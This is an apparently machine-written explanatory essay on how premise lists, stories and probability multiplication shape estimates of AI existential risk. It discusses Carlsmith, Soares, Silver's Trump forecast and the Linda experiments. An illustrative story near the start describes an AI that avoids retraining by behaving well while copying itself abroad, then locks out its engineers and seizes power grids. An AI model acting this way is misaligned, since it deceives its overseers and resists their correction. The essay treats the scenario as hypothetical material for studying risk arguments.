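# How the structure of an argument affects judgments of AI risk

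## The same risk as a list of premises and as a story

For more than two decades, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether advanced AI could permanently harm humanity. Some present the case for this risk as a list of premises that a reader can accept, deny or test one at a time, and a conclusion that follows from them. Others describe, event by event, how the harm might happen. People may judge the same risk differently depending on which version they read, and researchers in probability theory, psychology, forecasting and engineering have each studied part of that difference.

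Arguments about AI risk usually concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would not count if civilization recovered, but permanent rule by machines that nobody could overrule probably would, even if everyone survived.

Here is a scenario of that kind, written as a story:

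> In 2031 a drug company puts an AI system in charge of its research. Training has left the system with a drive to finish projects no matter what harm this causes, and it works out that its engineers would retrain it if they noticed. For two years it behaves perfectly while it copies itself onto rented servers abroad. In March 2033 it locks the engineers out. By summer its copies run the power grids and banks of twelve countries, and people never regain control of them.

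And here it is as four premises:

1. By 2035, companies will be able to build AI systems that plan and act better than human experts in science, business and persuasion.
2. If so, at least one company will deploy such a system with goals that its developers did not intend.
3. If so, that system will seek power over people in order to reach its goals.
4. If so, people will fail to stop it and will permanently lose control of their future.

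With the list, a critic can say exactly where she stops agreeing. She might grant the first three premises but reject the fourth because she thinks early grabs for power would be clumsy and would put everyone on guard. She might also notice that the fourth premise contains two claims, that people fail to stop a system and that they never regain control, and ask the author to separate them. But the list doesn't explain how a program in a research department comes to run a power grid, and if that is what she doubts, she has little to attack.

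The story supplies a mechanism, along with details that the author doesn't need to defend. If a critic objects that a drug company would notice the copying, the author can replace it with a bank. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points to a harder version of the problem: any pathway to ruin that a human can describe in detail by definition does not require superhuman intelligence. The author can therefore answer every objection by saying that a real superintelligence would find something better, but the story is then little evidence of the risk.

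A critic can also infer too much from a weak story. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people find a machine takeover implausible and then dismiss the whole risk, although he sees other routes to disaster, such as a doomsday cult that uses an AI system to design a virus. It is easy to make the same mistake with the list of premises. If premise 4 is false, this argument fails, but that doesn't show whether a cult could use AI to cause a disaster.

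### Splitting, precision and vividness

The two versions differ in three respects at once. Splitting, or decomposition, is whether the author breaks the case into parts that the reader judges separately. Precision is how exactly the author words each claim, with dates, thresholds and definitions that would let two people agree later on whether it came true. Vividness is how concrete the account is and how easily a reader can picture it. Premise lists tend to be more split and less vivid than stories, but they are not necessarily more precise.

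A story is often more specific than a list of premises. The story above gives a month, a year and a number of countries, while premise 1 doesn't define "better than human experts". *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, dates its events throughout. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* collects short lists of premises, and one list includes the claim that AI will "markedly increase" the speed at which people develop other harmful technologies. A reader can deny that premise without denying the others, but no measurement would settle whether it is true, because there is no agreed threshold for a marked increase.

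Some premises in a list may also be more precise than others. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage in one of his six premises but refers to "strong incentives" in another. Reviewers and forecasters later put numbers on these premises. Carlsmith himself warns that he is attaching subjective probabilities to imprecise claims.

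That warning touches on a confusion between precise claims and precise numbers. "There is a 7.3% chance that AI goes badly" contains a precise number, but "goes badly" is vague. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accuses longtermist writers (those who give great weight to the far future) of this kind of false precision, and calls the borrowing of mathematical form in moral and political arguments a pretense of rigor. The criticism is fair when nobody can justify the decimal point. It applies less to splitting an argument into parts, which an author can do without numbers.

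Some of the vagueness is deliberate, or should be. Nielsen observes that the strongest case for extinction risk would describe a concrete pathway to it, but that a convincing description of, say, a cheap homemade superweapon would itself create the danger. Responsible writers therefore leave the crucial steps vague, and critics complain, with some justification, that nobody explains how extinction would happen.

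Suppose a psychologist gives one group the story and another group the four premises, and the story's readers are more worried afterward. The cause could be the drug company and its locked-out engineers, the dates, or not being asked to stop and judge each step. To find out, she would have to change one feature at a time. For example, she could compare the premises with and without dates, or compare the story with a version in which the company and its engineers are anonymous and abstract.

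### What a study can measure

Studies also differ in what they count as an effect. There are at least five candidates:

- stated probability, the number a person gives for the event;
- concern, meaning how worried the person is or how high they rank the problem;
- persuasion, a move toward the author's conclusion or toward a policy the author favors;
- accuracy, how well stated probabilities match what later happens;
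- how well the source of a disagreement is located, that is, whether two people who differ can name the claim that divides them.

A change in one response to an argument, such as a probability estimate, is no evidence of a change in another, such as worry or support for regulation. Someone who reads the takeover story may lower her estimate from 10% to 5%, because the steps look shakier when laid out, and still worry more. She may support stricter regulation at either figure. Two other readers might put the chance of the scenario at 2% and 40%, then go through the premises together and find that they agree on the first three and disagree only about whether people could stop such a system. Neither has changed their estimate, so this would count as a failure in a study of persuasion. But they now know what to argue about, and Carlsmith says his main hope for his report is this kind of productive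 debate, more than any particular number.

Accuracy is the hardest of the five to measure. Researchers can't score forecasts of extinction against past extinctions, so they have to use nearer and smaller questions. A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts by persuading people to act differently. Nielsen imagines a convincing proof, published around 1940, that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would then have been much less likely to build and use them. For a related reason, he dislikes the phrase "probability of doom". The outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, and a single number tends to hide those choices.

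### Conditional probability and two shapes of argument

Because premises 2 to 4 include the words "if so", the reader is estimating a conditional probability for each, which is the probability of a claim assuming that certain other claims are true. A reader may think humanity is very unlikely to lose control to AI, because she doubts that anyone will build systems capable of taking it, and still think there is an 80% chance of losing control if someone does build them.

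In the usual notation a vertical bar stands for "given", and the probability of the whole four-step scenario is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3).

Suppose both of the readers above give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for the first three terms, which multiply to about 0.5. One reader then gives 0.04 for the last term and arrives at 2%, while the other gives 0.8 and arrives at 40%. Their twentyfold disagreement about the scenario comes entirely from the last term.

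An argument of this form is conjunctive because its conclusion is reached only if every premise holds. A disjunctive argument needs just one of several routes to hold. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and no less probable than the most probable condition in a disjunctive one. Carlsmith's argument is the standard conjunctive example. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued disjunctively that many separate things could each cause ruin.

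*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with a slow accumulation of damage to political and economic life that ends in collapse. These two routes form a simple disjunctive case, since either one is enough for disaster. If the sudden route has a 10% chance and the slow one 20%, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Real cases mix conjunctive and disjunctive structures. A disaster might occur if two conditions are both met, or if a third is met on its own.

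The shape of an argument can depend on which outcome one asks about. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the two premises that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The argument for destruction needs both premises, while survival requires only one to be false. The paper therefore sorts the ways that could happen: a technical plateau, a ban on further development, successful alignment (systems that pursue goals compatible with human values), or reliable oversight of the systems that are not aligned. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that this approach is unusual because the optimist has to supply the stories. People debating AI risk normally assume that humanity survives and ask the pessimist for a story of how it doesn't.

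The framework also shows that a tidy argument can be imprecise. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc numbers the two premises and the conclusion and notes that they cover the next few thousand years, so the forecast is very hard to check.

Lists of routes are also rarely complete. Leonard Dung objected that the four stories leave out ways of surviving, such as a world in which many AI systems exist and the friendly ones restrain the rest. If a route to survival is missing, the calculated risk is too high, and the method yields only an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but expect the error to be small. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have listed illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter, it would be odd for him to stay away for some other reason. The comparison seems to overstate the method's reliability, because people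 have seen many guests miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive the arrival of superhuman machines. A list like Carlsmith's errs in the opposite direction, because it covers only one route to catastrophe and so multiplying its probabilities underestimates the total risk.

### From thought experiments to numbered premises

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book covers how people might create a superintelligence, then the dangers, then strategies for avoiding them. According to a review by Brundage (2015), Bostrom holds that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic. A thought experiment about a paperclip factory became the usual illustration of this worry. The factory's owner gives a superintelligent machine the goal of maximizing paperclip production, and the machine takes over the world's resources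 and turns them into paperclips.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, Garfinkel (2018) questioned three assumptions in that story. It assumes that a single system leaps far ahead of every other in a short time, that its makers then give it a simple goal, and that it pursues that goal in a way that violates what they meant. Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect the leap. He added that the order is usually reversed in machine learning, where developers first specify a goal or a source of feedback and the system grows more capable afterward. Trained systems can also already do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognizing faces, so it was unclear why failing to specify human preferences exactly would be fatal.

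Garfinkel had to extract the premises himself before he could make these objections, which was part of his complaint. The published case relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimization power" and on toy examples, and hardly any skeptical expert had written a point-by-point rebuttal. He did not consider his doubts decisive, and he remained fairly optimistic about AI safety as a field to work in. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* agrees with him about the missing critics, and suggests that machine-learning researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng found the arguments so obviously misguided that they saw no point in a detailed reply.

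Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) documents such a change. It shows that much of Bostrom's book relies on the assumption of a sudden jump in capability. The book uses this assumption to argue that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that developers could not solve alignment by trial and error, and that a system would behave well until it was strong enough to turn on its makers. Later writers, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, dropped this assumption but still worried about alignment. Others turned to misuse, great-power war, or competition that erodes human values. These newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and Adamczewski asked people in the field which ones actually motivated them.

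People are supposed to change their arguments when they learn something, so drift doesn't prove motivated reasoning. Carlsmith grants that the arguments shifted somewhat but maintains that their core has been fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reason to disempower people. He never treated the sudden jump as essential. For the years before 2021, it is hard to tell whether he or Adamczewski is closer to the truth, because so few authors had written down their premises.

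Carlsmith's report of that year did so, and others followed. But in 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers was still asking publicly for a canonical statement of the argument for AI doom. After an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's earliest proponents, he still saw "no clear central chain of reasoning". That remark prompted Erhardt (2023) to attempt a formal version in *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers*. Perhaps no such chain exists, and people come to expect disaster through many separate pieces of evidence, none of them indispensable. If so, a numbered list is useful for organizing a discussion, but it poorly describes why people believe the conclusion.

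Academic philosophers have since produced more careful versions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, go through the argument from power-seeking in stages, asking whether AI systems would seek power, whether they would get it and whether catastrophe could follow. Equally rigorous scholarly objections have been slower to appear. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) still found them scarce seven years after Garfinkel's talk. Later that year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which puts a long story of takeover in the middle of its argument.

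## What multiplying the steps of a risk argument does to the answer

Once an author has numbered the premises of an argument, a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply them. Carlsmith did this with the six premises of his own argument. Critics objected to some of his numbers and to the multiplication itself, which they think pushes almost any forecast toward zero.

The rule behind the multiplication, the same one that gave 2% and 40% for the takeover scenario, is a theorem, and nobody in the dispute denies it. For three claims,

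P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

By the chain rule, the probability that claims A, B and C are all true is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). The shortcut P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is safe only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning some are true doesn't change the probability of the rest.

For a disjunctive argument with two routes, the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

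where the subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice. With more routes it is easier to use the chain rule to find the chance that none of them happens, and then subtract that from 1.

### When the premises share a hidden cause

Suppose a dangerous AI system escapes only if three safeguards fail: the developer's tests, an outside inspection and the government's power to shut the system down. There is a 50% chance the country is careless about AI. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing in a careless country and a 10% chance in a careful one, and within either kind of country the failures are independent. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of country she lives in should give each safeguard, taken alone, a 50% chance of failing.

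If she multiplies those three figures, she gets 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. The chain rule gives the same answer if she updates each probability to account for the earlier failures. If the tests fail, the country is probably careless, so the chance that the inspection fails too rises from 50% to 82%. If both fail, the chance that the shutdown fails is 89%. With six such safeguards, the correct answer is 27%, but multiplying the 50% figures gives 1.6%, which is too low by a factor of 17.

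Suppose instead that the system escapes if any one of the three safeguards fails. The shortcut of treating the failures as independent gives 87.5%, but the correct answer is 63.5%, because the failures cluster in the careless country. A hidden cause of this kind therefore makes the conclusion of a conjunctive argument more likely than the shortcut suggests, and that of a disjunctive argument less likely.

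When someone calls the case for a risk disjunctive, it is easy to forget that the separate reasons can fail together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the word to the claim that AI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering. AI would have many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and each is supposed to be enough on its own. But if scientific progress depends mainly on slow physical experiments, speed and mathematical ability could both be insufficient, for the same reason.

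### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages, with at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. The page *multiple stage fallacy* on the website Arbital lists the stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame.

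By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that month, used the gap to illustrate a general warning. People list the stages on the way to some outcome, multiply, get a small number and believe it. He thinks they go wrong in three ways:

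- They fail to condition far enough. When they judge a later stage, they don't fully imagine a world in which all the earlier ones have happened.
- They ignore other routes. Some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
- They drift toward middling probabilities, so that each added stage lowers the answer. A motivated skeptic will be tempted to add stages.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important of these is the failure to condition, and suspects that Silver made this mistake. Silver knew what a conditional probability is, but when he thought about the spring of 2016 he was probably still picturing Trump as he was in the summer of 2015, a candidate he expected to fade. If Trump had already won New Hampshire and outlasted most of his rivals, he would be a stronger candidate, in a party that liked him more than Silver had thought.

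Some laboratory evidence suggests that people find this kind of imagining hard. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton students to estimate the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 election. One group of 20 first watched the experimenter look up his result in a different state. Another 20 were only told to suppose that result, and a control group of 20 heard about no other state. The average estimates were 64% for the students who learned the result, 53% for those who supposed it and 51% for the control group. Supposing the result had almost no effect on the estimates and did not help accuracy much. The students who supposed it did about as well as if they had answered 50% every time.

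The groups were small. In two further experiments with decks of cards, learners and supposers gave nearly identical estimates on average, although the learners were again more accurate. Still, if readers of a risk argument behave like these students, putting "if so" in front of a premise won't be enough to make them condition on it.

The other two errors are harder to find in Silver's forecast. The *endgame* stage proved unnecessary, as *multiple stage fallacy* points out, because Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much. On the error of choosing middling probabilities, he notes that the market's 74% corresponds to roughly 90% for accumulating the delegates and 80% for then winning the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence would hesitate to assign two such high probabilities in a row.

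One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, and Yudkowsky allows that a low initial figure might have been reasonable. The comparison between 25% and 74% is better evidence, but it concerns only the last two stages. Using the market's 74% for those stages and leaving the first four at 50% each raises the August forecast from 1.6% to only 4.6%. Most of Silver's pessimism was therefore about the early stages, and it may have had little to do with multiplication.

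Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* attributes the error instead to analysts' commitment to "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders effectively choose the nominee, which made it hard for them to accept the polls. Someone who held that theory could have dismissed Trump without splitting the race into stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later concession that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", but that remark leaves open whether the theory or the arithmetic was more to blame.

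### One half per step

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objects that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each a probability of about one half, and so give the conclusion a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three. If instead any one of the n claims is enough for the conclusion, the same habit gives a probability near 63 in 64 for six claims and 7 in 8 for three.

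The table shows how much the number of steps affects the answer at different levels of confidence, assuming a person gives the same conditional probability at every step.

| Steps | All needed, 50% each | All needed, 80% each | All needed, 95% each | Any one enough, 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 86% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 74% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% | 99.9% |

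Carlsmith had anticipated part of this, writing in his report that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which would make their estimate depend on the number of premises. He therefore added an appendix with a three-premise version. Soares welcomed the shorter version but remained suspicious, because Carlsmith's answer of about 5% is close to the geometric mean of 1 in 64 and 1 in 8.

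Carlsmith arrived at about 5% with both versions, which requires an average of 61% per premise when there are six and 37% when there are three. Someone who defaulted to 50% for each premise would have got 1.6% from the long version and 12.5% from the short one. The match between Carlsmith's results is only weak evidence against such a bias, because he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across versions and may have adjusted one set to fit the other. Soares also tried both versions, and his quick estimates fell from 77% with three premises to about 69% with six, a drop he blames on the same bias in himself.

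### Which side gets the conjunction

Carlsmith's appendix also states the argument in a positive form, in which the reader judges how likely people are to avoid each step toward disaster. He wanted to counter the feeling that a good skeptic gives low probabilities to whatever claim she is considering. Soares replied that the argument's structure is unchanged and still favors survival, because only one premise has to fail for catastrophe to be avoided.

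Soares wants a second argument, in which survival requires several things at once. For example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the research culture is competent and takes alignment seriously. Someone trying to be modest might answer 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says that these aren't his own numbers. He argues that an author who has only written an argument in which catastrophe requires several things at once has not yet noticed how much survival requires, and has to reconcile the two arguments.

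The two estimates are compatible because they are bounds on different things. Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives a risk of 5%, which is only a minimum, as he says, because there are other routes to catastrophe. If Soares's three conditions are all necessary for survival, multiplying their probabilities gives the maximum chance of survival, so the risk in his example is at least 77.5%.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree, though, about how far each bound is from the truth. In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith says he doesn't expect the routes his premises leave out to account for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. That would put his total at no more than about 10%. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research community if the problem were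 easy. If people had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, and always survived when all three hold, the 22.5% would rise to 46%.

Soares later published a much longer list of conditions for survival in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022, under the username So8res). It covers the state of the world (some leading organization must have a workable plan and enough time), the technical work (researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it) and the organization that builds AGI first (its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones). He put the chance of ruin above 90%.

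So8res also answered the objection that he was now committing the fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, which is the hidden cause from the worked example. The chance of survival is therefore greater than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he adds to the list, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity is. This is a significant concession, because the length of his list then adds little to the case. A skeptic should mainly ask why he is so sure that governments and companies won't become more competent as the danger becomes obvious.

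A reader of that post, titotal, also pointed out that the list assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity if it got loose. An author can leave this assumption in the background when listing the steps to survival, but would have to defend it when listing the steps to catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, then defended the assumption, citing among other things how quickly AI overtook the best human players at Go.

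Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related complaint. He thinks the report frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when it should ask how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Players of strategy board games take the second approach when they aim for a position from which they expect to win. Lifland also worries that readers of Carlsmith's premises picture one AI system, or a few, and ask whether those would disempower people, when the question is whether anyone will ever deploy a system that does. If 20 developers each independently have a 10% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one does is 88%, a probability that few people would assign to a premise.

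Carlsmith replied that a question about winning is too broad, since it also covers the misuse of well-behaved AI, risks unrelated to AI, and merely mediocre futures. Lifland accepted that those lie outside the report, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to count as safe. That request is reasonable, and Carlsmith could meet it without giving up his premises.

### Whether it is a fallacy

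Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid the method altogether, and says he has never used it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the three errors he identifies, because all are mistakes in applying the chain rule that a careful person could in principle correct. Several commenters on his post complained that the word "fallacy" lets people dismiss an argument for having stages, without showing that any of the numbers is wrong. They have a point, since the charge was later made against a five-stage estimate of 2.6% for AI catastrophe whose author had made each stage conditional on the earlier ones.

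Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case, and Kaufman answered him point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman replied that his estimates were conditional, as a footnote said. For instance, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics company goes out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He could find no other route with a serious chance, since he put physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1%. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work, had set a threshold before doing the calculation, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

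Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and absorb their implications. He called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously, though he still thinks the method is probably good in general. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed what Kaufman might have missed. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage go well. If they do, a likely explanation is that cryonics has become a big, successful industry, which would also make revival technology more likely.

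Leaving a claim undivided can also mislead, because readers may miss how much it assumes. Readers who assess a takeover story as a whole are vulnerable to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. Carlsmith gave this as a reason to keep listing premises, even though he takes the multiple-stage worry seriously.

In his replies to Soares, he also says that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation captures without exaggerating. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you combines separate unlikely events, so it would be wrong to judge it as one claim. But if a single factor drives several premises, the author should make that factor a premise. For Silver, that might have meant asking how likely it was that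 Trump was a really effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win the nomination in each case.

This works perfectly in the example of the three safeguards. An analyst who first asks whether the country is careless, and then multiplies within each case, gets 36.5% without having to imagine anything difficult. But she has to know which factor to ask about. When Carlsmith looked for such a factor behind his own premises, his main candidates were a fast and concentrated takeoff in AI capability, general incompetence in civilization, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. He saw little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives. Soares agreed that some arguments are truly conjunctive and others disjunctive, and said that survival was the conjunctive one. Neither gave a test for deciding which arguments are which, and Carlsmith calls the skill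 involved a kind of taste.

The possibility that Yudkowsky might be right in general deserves more attention. People usually estimate the steps toward catastrophe because somebody else has predicted it. If the first three steps then happen as that person predicted, a doubter should trust the predictor more about the fourth, even if she can't see what is wrong with her own reasoning. This is central to the argument in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, a claim its author holds with 75% confidence. But the predictor earns this trust only by making the predictions in advance and risking being wrong. Many people expected companies to build more capable AI, so the fact that companies did so is weak evidence about who is right on whether it will seek power.

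The best practical argument for splitting is that good forecasters do it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large research program on forecasting, recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time". Another forecaster, discussing Carlsmith's report, said that splitting helps with geopolitical questions because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a skirmish turning into a war. He thought his longest chain had four steps. Kaufman adds that businesses estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who get through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the final share directly.

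All of this is testimony rather than measurement, and forecasters can't check their estimates against thousands of civilizations building advanced AI, as a shop can against thousands of visitors. But the evidence on the other side is no better. Yudkowsky offered two examples, one of them disputed, and a commenter on his post saw no particular evidence that the error happens often. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, which sides with Yudkowsky on the direction of the bias, also reports no good empirical evidence of it. A commenter there offered an argument instead, but it relied on the method he was attacking. He put a skilled forecaster's chances of not underestimating each of six stages at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%, multiplied them, and concluded that the forecaster had just an 8% chance of building a correct model.

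### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The most ambitious use of the method on an AI forecast was an entry in an essay contest held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The judges' own stated probabilities for artificial general intelligence by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that these were far too high. Both worked on AI in industry, and Sanders had a strong record in forecasting competitions. They took the contest's definition to mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is deployed at scale. They split this outcome into ten events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

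| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
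| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4%. They admit that this answer is low "by construction", because multiplying almost any ten probabilities gives a low number. They then defend themselves against the charge of making two of Yudkowsky's three errors, though they don't use his name for them.

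The paper allows for other routes to AI by describing its events generically, without assuming any particular algorithm or type of AI. Its one strong assumption, which it defends at length, is that the AI will run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. This defense is fairly good. Robots would be an odd requirement for a dangerous AI, but they make sense here because the paper's definition covers nearly all valuable work, and much of that work is physical.

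In conditioning each step on the earlier ones, they expect a world on its way to transformative AI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, and to have much cheaper chips. But they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war, since a country that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage may attack. In these respects, earlier successes make later ones less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares both write as if proper conditioning raises the later probabilities. It clearly should have in Silver's case, but whether it does in general depends on the subject.

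"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" has no safeguard against the drift toward middling probabilities, and the problem seems worst in its first two steps, the algorithms and the faster learning. The summary of the reasoning for each begins "Hard to say". The paper puts the first at 60% and the second at 40%, which together cut the forecast to 24%. Those numbers look like guesses, and a breakthrough in algorithms could easily bring faster learning with it. The 16% for running costs has more support. It combines a wide range of guesses about how much computing an AI would need, centered on the human brain, with an estimate that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and will improve by a factor of 100 at most.

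We can check how much the splitting itself contributes by deleting the five kinds of derailment, which look like the padding Yudkowsky warns about, since an author could easily have put them in one line. This only raises the answer from 0.4% to 1.1%. We can also put the derailments back and raise faster learning to 70%, running costs to 40%, robots to 80% and production to 70%, to allow for a common cause such as rapid progress across the whole field. That gives 3.5%. So the low forecast doesn't depend on one badly conditioned step, and anyone who believes the answer is 30% has to think that several of the paper's numbers are much too low.

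Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that getting above 10% seems to take probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". Reaching 10% would take an average of 79% per step, compared with 58% in their own estimates. Yudkowsky would say that the feeling that they are too high can't be trusted when there are ten numbers to multiply. Readers who share his suspicion can substitute their own figures, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite them to. They will then have to choose between raising the 16% for running costs, which rests on claims about brains and transistors that an engineer could dispute, and the 40% for faster learning, which has very little support.

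## Laboratory experiments on detail, splitting and imagined events

Soares expects a list of premises to push estimates of AI catastrophe down, while Carlsmith worries that a story judged as a whole pushes them up. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s, though not in judgments about AI. They mostly asked students about familiar matters such as illness, elections and cars that won't start.

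### When an added detail raises the estimate

The best-known of these experiments concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The longer description can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

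Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how closely each description resembled Linda. She doesn't sound like a bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist improves the match. When the experimenters described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less likely than either part.

Training did not eliminate the error. Of 32 doctoral students in decision science, 85% made it when the two statements appeared in a list of eight. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better in a version that made the comparison obvious, but 36% still got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman also gave case histories to 103 doctors. One patient had a blood clot in her lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank the two symptoms together as more probable than partial paralysis alone,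 and the error rate averaged 91% across five such cases.

Some critics reply that people in these experiments are following the rules of conversation, and may take "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the shorter description to say that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is a feminist, and 57% of 75 students still rated the longer one more likely. Of another 60 students, asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the longer one. In the experiment with doctors, 60 of 62 said they had taken each symptom to be one among several, as the instructions intended. Misreading may therefore explain about a third of the errors with Linda, but probably not the rest.

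The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had a different objection. He argued that many such errors disappear when the question is about frequencies ("how many out of 100?") instead of probabilities. Collins reviews this argument with some sympathy in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, and Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support it. They asked students about a health survey of men in British Columbia, and counted how many gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had a heart attack.

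| What the students estimated | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, including the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

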